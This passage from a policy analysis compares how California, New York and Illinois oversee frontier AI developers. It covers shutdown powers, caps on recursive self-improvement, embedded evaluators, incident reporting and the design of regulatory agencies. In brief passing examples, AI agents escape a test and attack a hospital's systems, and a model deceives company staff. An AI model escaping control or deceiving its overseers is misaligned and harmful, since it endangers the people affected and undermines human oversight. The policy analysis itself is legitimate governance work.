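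**Baseline standards.** The state would set minimum standards that all AI companies must follow. Such a standard could require Tamarack to run a difficult safety test that it had left out of its own framework. The Division's guidance, as proposed in early 2024, would have had a similar effect.

The proposed standards would also cover more companies, which would address Newsom's 2024 objection that SB 1047 left out small but dangerous models. But they would apply even to a three-person company with a harmless product, unless legislators based the requirements on risk.

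Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, whereas SB 1047 left testing to developers. Earlier testing matters because the attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, so a check just before release would have come too late.

Developers would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 1047 would have required the Attorney General to ask a court for that order.

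An official can act faster than a court, which could matter if a model were attacking a power grid. But a mistaken shutdown could do harm, since hospitals and businesses might depend on the model. The law would have to define an emergency, limit how long an order lasted and give the company a quick way to challenge it. Even a justified order would not stop copies that other people had already downloaded.

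**Self-improving AI.** The report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office defines as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". SB 1047 had no equivalent power.

The state would not use this power immediately, according to the report quoted on AI Special Session's campaign page, *Newsom*: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaigners say the state could act once automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe. They want the cap now because they think it may be too late once the danger is clear.

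The case for waiting is that nobody knows the right limit, and a bad one could stop useful research, including safety research. Waiting only works if officials can see what is happening inside the companies, so the report's call for transparency about automated research is important. The definition also needs work. If an AI model did almost all the research on its successor and one employee approved the final design, a company could argue that the process had human input and the cap did not apply.

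### Who would use these powers?

The governor's announcement assigns the new powers to "the state". It neither proposes nor rules out a new agency, and it does not name an existing body to write the standards, order a shutdown or impose a cap. Cal OES has experience with emergencies, GovOps already handles the work on auditors, and the Attorney General has investigators, but none of them does all three jobs.

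In early December, Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker proposed the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs could devote to recursive self-improvement. The labs would have to produce monthly safety reports and have them independently verified. Cal OES would adjust the caps every three months.

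If the cap were 20 percent and Tamarack had 100,000 chips, the company could use at most 20,000 of them for this work. Cal OES would have to decide what counted and whether 20 percent was still safe, then decide both again three months later. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) described the proposed caps as "speed limits".

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom asked Congress to adopt the state's framework or treat it as a minimum, which would leave states free to go further.

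### What AB 1 would do

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, on 7 December. The bill would amend the system that SB 53 created. Its sponsors are Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, two advocacy groups that also backed SB 53.

According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), the strictest duties would apply to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. SB 53 instead uses a threshold of more than $500 million in revenue. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reported that the bill would cover more companies and extend the state's rules to model development.

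The new test makes sense for this technology because a well-funded laboratory can train a dangerous model before it has anything to sell. Suppose Tamarack spends $150 million a year on frontier research and has no revenue. SB 53 treats it as a smaller developer, with lighter duties and no penalties, while AB 1 would treat it as a large one. SB 1047 might not have covered it either if none of its models cost more than $100 million in computing power.

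#### Evaluators inside the company

AB 1 would require large developers to accept embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within the company. The state would assign these evaluators, so Tamarack could not replace a strict one with a friendlier one. SB 1047, by contrast, let developers choose their own auditors.

Embedded evaluators could also see problems that an annual audit would miss. Depending on what access the final law provides, an evaluator with a legal right to be inside the company might not need to accept the limits that METR and Redwood Research agreed to when they investigated OpenAI.

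Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share the staff's assumptions and may hope to work there later. Their access to valuable secrets would be another risk. Bauer-Kahan's summary does not explain who would pay the evaluators, which state body would assign them, or whether they would have to come from the organisations approved under SB 813.

Qualified people may be the hardest thing to find. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported for CalMatters that dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, so California would be competing for the same specialists. The timing could at least work, since an ordinary California bill that becomes law in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, a month after GovOps's later deadline.

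#### Faster incident reports

AB 1 would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include the losses of control in the summer of 2026. Developers would have to report an incident to the government within 24 hours, or to an authority within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

Suppose Tamarack discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that its AI agents have escaped from a test and are attacking a hospital's computers:

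| Law or bill | When Tamarack would have to report |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 | By 9 a.m. on Thursday, if the attack demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm |
| SB 53 | By 9 a.m. on Tuesday to an appropriate authority and within 15 days to Cal OES, if the attack is a critical safety incident and patients are in imminent danger |
| AB 1 | By 10 a.m. on Monday if patients are in imminent danger; otherwise by 9 a.m. on Tuesday |

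The example assumes that the reporting period starts when Tamarack discovers the attack. If so, AB 1 would not necessarily have given the state early warning of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI traced that attack to its own test only after it had ended. Faster reporting would help more when a developer notices a problem while it is still happening.

Trade associations objected to SB 53's 15-day deadline because developers might not know all the facts in time. That objection is stronger against a 24-hour deadline. It would matter less if the first report could be a brief warning that the company corrects later, as SB 53 allows, and a report due within one hour could hardly be more than that. Developers might also report every minor fault to be safe, which the 2025 Working Group had wanted to avoid. AB 1 would trade more unnecessary reports for fewer missed incidents.

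Developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. Bauer-Kahan's office promises stronger whistleblower protection too.

#### Emergency orders

Unlike SB 53, AB 1 would let Cal OES issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one. In the hospital example, Cal OES might order Tamarack to disconnect its agents and hand over their activity logs.

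AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials could also stop a company from training a model in an emergency. This power fits Bauer-Kahan's description if the model being trained is causing the incident. Her summary refers only to incidents, and stopping a training run because the finished model might be dangerous would be a much broader power.

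The table compares the main powers with those that Newsom vetoed.

| Power | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 | Proposed in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set safety standards | GovOps, with Board approval; developers had to consider its guidance | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state, with compulsory standards (GovOps report) |
| Check developers from outside | Auditor hired by the developer every year | No compulsory checks | Evaluators assigned by the state (AB 1) |
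| Order a model shut down | A court, at the Attorney General's request | Nobody | The state, in an emergency (GovOps report) |
| Order a company to contain an incident | A court, at the Attorney General's request | Nobody | Cal OES (AB 1) |
| Limit self-improving AI | Nobody | Nobody | The state, if the risk grows (GovOps report); Cal OES, through quarterly caps (Bonta and Becker's bill) |

Most of these proposals are tougher than SB 1047, and AB 1's emergency orders would give Cal OES a power no version of the Division had. The orders would also shift authority in a crisis from an elected Attorney General and a judge to an office under the governor. The two positions Cal OES has for SB 53 are for handling reports, not for deciding within hours whether a company should disconnect its models.

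## When do states create a new office for a technology, and when do they use existing ones?

After California passed SB 53, New York and Illinois adopted similar laws on frontier AI but assigned the work to different kinds of agencies. New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. Illinois, much like California, chose its emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020, is more independent than any of these bodies. A governor's wish to keep control comes closest to explaining all four choices, but it explains who is put in charge better than it explains whether a state creates a new office.

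### New York's office for frontier AI

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. Her approval depended on legislators passing changes they had already agreed with her, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley.

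The deal on New York's RAISE Act changed who would oversee developers. An article on the legal site Mondaq describes a requirement that developers give two existing bodies, the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services and the Attorney General, access to their full safety protocols. In the final version, developers send their safety reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services instead of to the Attorney General, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

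The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same compute threshold, revenue test and four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53, so the doubt over whether OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face counted as an incident would have come up in New York too. But developers must report incidents to New York's office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for Cal OES. A large developer also needs the New York office's agreement to send its summaries of internal risks less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to notify Cal OES.

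From 2028, the office must also send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with any changes it recommends to the law. California split this work between its Department of Technology, which advises on which companies the state's law should cover, and Cal OES, which receives the incident reports.

The biggest difference is that New York's office can write rules. It may adopt regulations to carry out the act "as needed", and may consider new reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. Suppose Tamarack, the fictional company from the earlier examples, reports that one of its models deceived its staff. The office could adopt a rule requiring developers to explain, some months after an incident, what they have fixed, while California would need a new bill to require this.

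This power has limits. The examples in the act all concern information, such as plans for sharing it or sending safety frameworks to the office. If the office made a rule telling Tamarack which tests to run before a release, Tamarack could argue in court that the rule went beyond what a disclosure law allows.

Large developers must also register by filing a statement of their addresses, main owners and contacts every two years. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without one. The act does not expressly allow the office to reject a complete statement, so registration differs from a typical licence. After a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement. A full year of fines would total $365,000, a small amount for a large developer. For more serious violations, the Attorney General can ask a court for penalties of up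 to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

DFS divides the cost of running the law among the developers "in pro rata shares", but the act does not define how to calculate a share. If the office cost $3 million a year, about what California budgeted for SB 53, and five companies split it equally, each would pay $600,000.

The office's weak point is investigation, because the act gives it no express power to inspect a company or demand documents. Each developer must name three people to receive the office's inquiries, but the act specifies no consequence for unhelpful replies.

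New York has therefore created something close to the Frontier Model Division that California dropped in 2024, a small office that sits inside a larger department, collects reports and charges fees. It can write binding rules on reporting and impose small fines, which the Division could not have done under the version of the bill the Senate passed. But it has no stated role in advising developers on how to make their models safe, which was a large part of the Division's purpose.

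### Illinois's emergency agency

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. The act gives most of the work to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, the state's nearest equivalent to Cal OES.

An earlier bill followed California more closely. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced in February, would have required the state's technology department to review the law's definitions and a consortium to plan a public computing cluster. Under the final law, the emergency agency recommends any updates itself.

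Illinois also gave its Attorney General a larger role than California did. Developers must send incident reports to both offices within 72 hours, and both must review them. In California, the Attorney General sees a report only if Cal OES chooses to share it.

Illinois's main addition is an annual audit. From 2028, every large developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has met the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor can read the unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send one to both state offices.

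This gives Illinois regular outside checks without a large public staff. But as with California's registered auditors, a developer that has promised little can pass easily. The act gives the emergency agency no general power to write rules, so the agency could not raise the standard.

Like New York, Illinois makes large developers register, charges them for the cost of the law and allows fines of $1,000 a day for failing to file. Registration begins in January 2027, but companies have until 2028 to publish their frameworks.

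### California's privacy agency

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) regulates how businesses use personal data, and SB 53 gave it no part in overseeing frontier AI. It belongs in the comparison with Cal OES because it is a dedicated technology regulator in the same state and has dealt with the same governor and many of the same companies. More than 9.3 million Californians voted for Proposition 24, the ballot measure that created the agency, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

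Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 24. Establishment of California Privacy Protection Agency*, a law firm's copy of the measure, sets out a five-member board. The governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the Attorney General, the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee appoint one each. Whoever appoints a member can also dismiss them, as would have been true on the Board of Frontier Models, but the governor can dismiss only two of the privacy agency's five board members. The board also hires its own executive director.

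Proposition 24 gave the California Privacy Protection Agency $5 million for its first year and $10 million for each year after, adjusted for the cost of living. The legislature amended the funding section in 2024 but kept this guarantee, according to the current text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.199.95*. By 2025 the agency had grown to 54 positions and a budget of about $15.8 million from three sources. SB 1047 included no standing appropriation for the Division.

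The California Privacy Protection Agency can write regulations, open investigations on its own initiative, audit businesses and issue subpoenas. After a hearing, it can impose fines, which the 2020 text capped at $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if it was intentional or involved a child's data. The Attorney General can still sue under the same privacy laws, as the California Attorney General's *California Officials Announce California Privacy Protection Agency Board Appointments* confirmed when the first board took office.

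The table compares the four arrangements. In New York and Illinois, the governor chooses the officials in charge and the state senate confirms them. Older laws set this process, and the RAISE Act and the Illinois law do not cover it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York | Illinois | California Privacy Protection Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main body** | Cal OES and the Attorney General | New office in DFS | Emergency management agency and the Attorney General | New independent agency |
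| **How it got the job** | Legislature gave existing bodies new duties in 2025 | Legislature created the office through the amended RAISE Act | Legislature gave existing bodies new duties in 2026 | Voters created it in 2020 |
| **Who chooses its leaders** | Governor appoints the head of Cal OES; voters elect the Attorney General | Governor appoints the superintendent to whom the office reports | Governor appoints the agency's head; voters elect the Attorney General | Governor appoints two of five board members; three others appoint one each |
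| **Funding** | General Fund, through the annual budget | Charges on large developers | Fees on large developers | At least $10 million a year from the General Fund, plus other money |
| **Can it make rules?** | Only to accept federal reporting standards | Yes, including new reporting duties | No general power in the act | Yes |
| **Can it investigate?** | Attorney General can; Cal OES has no such power under SB 53 | No express power in the act | Attorney General can; the act gives the agency no express power | Yes, with subpoenas and audits |
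| **Can it fine companies?** | No; the Attorney General must go to court | $1,000 a day for registration failures; the Attorney General must go to court for more | $1,000 a day for registration failures; the Attorney General must go to court for more | Yes, after a hearing |

### Does cost explain the choice?

A new office has to pay for a director, premises and support staff, so a state short of money might prefer to use an existing one. New York avoided this expense by making developers pay, which is consistent with this explanation.

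Cost alone does not explain why some states create a new office and others use an existing one. Illinois charges large developers and could have passed the cost of a new office on to them, but it used its existing emergency agency. California voters created a new privacy agency through Proposition 24, even though the measure committed the state to spending at least $10 million a year of public money.

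Cost probably had some influence on California's decision to drop the Division in 2024, when the state had a large deficit and critics complained about its overhead. But legislators removed the developer fees from SB 1047 at the same time, and SB 53 did not bring them back. A legislature trying mainly to save money would have kept the fees.

### Industry resistance to open-ended rules

Companies can plan for duties written into a law, but an office that can write rules may add more later. California fits this explanation well. Trade associations objected to the Division from the start, and in September 2025 legislators removed the Attorney General's power to change SB 53's definitions after opponents raised concerns about the bill.

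The Illinois law also fits because it grants no general rulemaking power, though the text alone doesn't show whether companies asked for that. According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker complained about special interests when he signed the law, but he was talking about Congress and the president.

New York is the clear exception, since its legislators gave an office open-ended power over the same companies a few months after California removed such a power from its own bill. The rest of the RAISE Act may have made that power easier for companies to accept. The amendments brought several key definitions closer to California's, and a rule that adds a report burdens a developer much less than one that delays a release.

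Voters created the privacy agency directly, so companies could not negotiate away its powers in the legislature and fought over its rules instead. The agency had drafted regulations on automated decision-making, which covers software that helps decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan. Businesses and their representatives wrote 90 percent of the comments on the draft before the agency held listening sessions around the state, according to Route Fifty's *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025).

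On 4 April 2025, the board narrowed key definitions and dropped limits on using personal data for targeted advertising and AI training. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025) reported board member Alastair Mactaggart's warning that if the rules passed, "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties". The board unanimously adopted the reduced version in July, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025). Consumer and labour groups criticised the result, and industry groups were also unhappy with it.

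Industry resistance therefore explains a good deal about an office's power and how boldly the office uses it, but it does not explain why New York created one.

### A governor's wish to keep control

A governor can veto a bill, so legislators have a reason to give new powers to agencies the governor can direct. All three frontier AI laws are consistent with this, and none created an independent board. Newsom appoints the director of Cal OES, Hochul appoints the superintendent who oversees the new office, and Pritzker appoints the head of the emergency agency.

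New York's negotiations are the best evidence that governors prefer an office they control. Hochul would sign the bill only if it was changed, and the changes sent safety reports to an office under her appointee instead of to the elected Attorney General. A few months earlier, California's September 2025 amendments had similarly moved incident reports from the Attorney General to Cal OES. Neither governor has publicly given control as the reason, and Hochul may simply have wanted a specialised office. But both states made the change late in negotiations that involved the governor.

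Illinois fits less well, because its Attorney General receives and must review every incident report. Governor Pritzker signed a law that gives an independently elected official almost as much information as the governor's own agency gets.

A governor who doesn't directly control an agency has to persuade it, as Newsom tried to do with the privacy agency. In April 2025, he wrote to its board, urging it to scale back the draft rules and warning of "significant unintended consequences", according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side*. He could not order the board to do so, and he had appointed only two of its five members.

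Newsom's influence on the outcome is hard to measure. The board made large cuts about three weeks before KQED reported his letter, so the letter did not cause them. But he wrote that his office had been raising the matter with the agency's staff for a year, so he could have had a real effect before the letter. The companies and legislators pressing for the same changes could have had one too.

This explanation predicts that legislators will rarely create an independent board to oversee a powerful industry, and in these cases only voters created one. It does not predict whether an office will be new, because a governor can control a new office inside a department as easily as an old one.

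### Specialised staff

Few people know how to test a frontier model, so a state might create an office to attract experts, or it might decide that it could not staff one.

New York could be an example of the first response, since bank supervisors do not learn through their work how to assess whether a model can design a pathogen. But the RAISE Act neither requires the office to hire AI specialists nor sets the number of staff it should have. Illinois left much of the expert work to private auditors, who must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. California gave Cal OES two positions and left most outside checking of developers' safety claims to volunteers, journalists and researchers.

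The privacy agency started with no staff of its own. Proposition 24 had the Attorney General's office lend it staff, at the agency's expense, until it could hire. Five years later it had lawyers, enforcement staff and policy specialists. Privacy lawyers are easier to find than AI safety researchers, but the example shows that a state can create a new office even if it is short of staff at the start.

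Specialists were lacking in all four cases, so this cannot explain why the states chose differently. It may be why none of the three frontier AI laws assigns model testing to a state body.

### The prospect of federal law

A state might not want to build a permanent AI office because Congress can override state AI laws, which could leave the office with nothing to do. New York created one despite this risk. The law firm Jones Walker pointed out that Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation.

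An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Only an act of Congress or a court ruling can do that, and Congress had not passed such an act as of early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI. None would override stronger state laws, but each would create a federal regulator in the Commerce Department. If a better-funded federal body collected the same reports as a state office, the state office could lose much of its purpose even if it kept all its legal powers.

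Some state leaders see federal inaction as a reason to go further. Pritzker argued at the signing that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass a similar law, and that states could build a national framework themselves. Scott Singer and colleagues wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 guide to carrying out SB 53 that California's experience could give the federal government real-world evidence for its own policy. On that view, a state's work has value even if Congress later replaces it.

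The possibility of federal law did affect the details of all three acts. Each lets developers follow an approved federal standard in place of some state duties, but the terms differ:

- In California, a federal standard can replace only the duty to report incidents, and the developer does not have to send Cal OES a copy of its federal reports.
- New York's substitute also covers only incident reports, but the developer must send its office a copy at the same time as it reports to the federal government.
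- In Illinois, a federal standard can replace the state's requirements more broadly, but only if it includes independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own.

New York's version protects the state office most, because the office would keep receiving information after a federal system began. Illinois's version gives up more to a federal system, but only under stricter conditions.

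KQED reported that the privacy agency's board also had to consider whether technology lobbyists might ask Trump and Congress to replace California's privacy protections with weaker federal ones. By then the agency had existed for more than four years, so the threat could affect how ambitious its rules were but not whether it was created.

### The case for a dedicated office

The main argument for a dedicated office is that overseeing frontier AI would be its whole job. Cal OES also handles wildfires and earthquakes, and in a bad fire season its leaders will have little time for a developer's quarterly summary. A specialised office can also build knowledge from one report to the next. If Tamarack described the same weakness in three summaries in a row, an official who had read them all would be more likely to notice.

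The privacy agency's record supports this. It has written rules, brought enforcement cases, and built a system that lets Californians use a single request to ask every registered data broker to delete their information. When legislators required that system in a 2023 law, they already had a suitable agency to build it. The agency also sponsored a 2025 law that requires web browsers to offer a setting that tells sites not to sell a user's data. An office with many other duties would have had less reason to push for that law.

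A legislature can also make an existing agency give a technology enough attention by requiring it to employ specialists, answer reports by a deadline and publish what it finds. Most of the problems at Cal OES come from the few duties and small staff that SB 53 and the budget gave it, so a new office with two employees and no duty to read the summaries would have done no better.

Supporters also argue that frontier AI changes quickly, and that an office can update rules without waiting for legislators. New York's office, for example, could respond to a new kind of incident with a new reporting requirement. In California and Illinois, officials can recommend a change, but the legislature has to pass it.

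The power to make rules does not guarantee speed. Under Proposition 24, California's privacy agency was expected to take over rulemaking around July 2021. It did not finish the rules that voters had required until 2025, after more than 3,000 comments and 11 board meetings, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply with those on automated decisions. SB 53, by contrast, went from introduction to signature in less than nine months. Once an office has rules in place, however, it can usually amend them faster than it wrote them.

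Some critics would prefer that no office write detailed rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules. This is a better argument against safety standards than against New York's office, whose rulemaking power mostly covers transparency.

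### The case for existing bodies

An existing body has staff, offices and computer systems on the day a law passes, so it should be able to start sooner than a new one. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, which would have left little time to set up a new agency.

The three frontier AI laws do not show a clear advantage for either approach. New York's new office will begin work on 1 January 2027, the same day by which large developers in the state must have safety frameworks in place. Illinois used an existing agency and still gave companies until 2028. In California, the positions for SB 53 began six months after the law took effect. The dates legislators chose and the timing of the budget mattered at least as much as whether the office was new.

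Existing bodies should also be cheaper, because they can share lawyers, payroll staff and buildings. New York's office gets much of this saving because it is part of DFS. A fully independent agency, such as the privacy agency, cannot share as much. The saving is small if the main expense is hiring people who understand frontier models, because the state has to pay them whichever body employs them.

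The enforcement argument for using an existing office is better. An Attorney General already has investigators and trial lawyers, and companies know that the office is willing to sue. A new office would need years to build the same reputation. All three frontier AI laws, including New York's, leave their largest penalties to the state's Attorney General, which suggests that legislators found this argument convincing. Illinois also pays the penalties into a fund under its Attorney General, which gives that office another reason to bring cases.

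However, a state can use both a specialised office and its Attorney General. The office can read the reports and pass suspicious ones to the Attorney General, as the Division would have done and as New York's office must at least consider doing. Overlapping powers can cause confusion, but Proposition 24 deals with this in a workable way. The privacy agency must pause a case if the Attorney General wants to take it over, and a business cannot be made to pay both for the same violation.

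The last argument concerns capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. An office that deals with five or six AI companies would depend on them for information and probably for recruits. An emergency agency also answers to hospitals, fire departments and local governments, so no single industry has as much influence over it.

The evidence is mixed on whether the privacy agency's retreat in 2025 was a case of regulatory capture. The agency regulates businesses in nearly every industry, which should have made it harder for one industry to dominate. Technology companies still lobbied it heavily, but so did unions and privacy groups, and the board had a legitimate reason to worry about lawsuits that its small staff could not handle. The agency also kept bringing enforcement cases, and its fines that year totaled millions of dollars.

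Existing bodies face the same pressure. In California, opponents persuaded legislators to remove the Attorney General's rulemaking power before the office could use it. A state can write protections against capture into the law that creates an office. For one year after board members leave, Proposition 24 bars them from working for a business the agency recently took action against, and for two years it bars them from being paid to lobby the agency. The RAISE Act has no such rules for its new office, although New York's general ethics laws apply to state employees.

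New York's funding creates a further risk. There are so few large developers that if one left the state, the others would have to pay more, and the office might hesitate to adopt a rule that could drive one away. The companies still have less influence than a client has over an auditor it hires, because DFS sets the charges and they cannot legally withhold them. Guaranteed public money, like the privacy agency's, would remove the problem, but taxpayers would have to pay.
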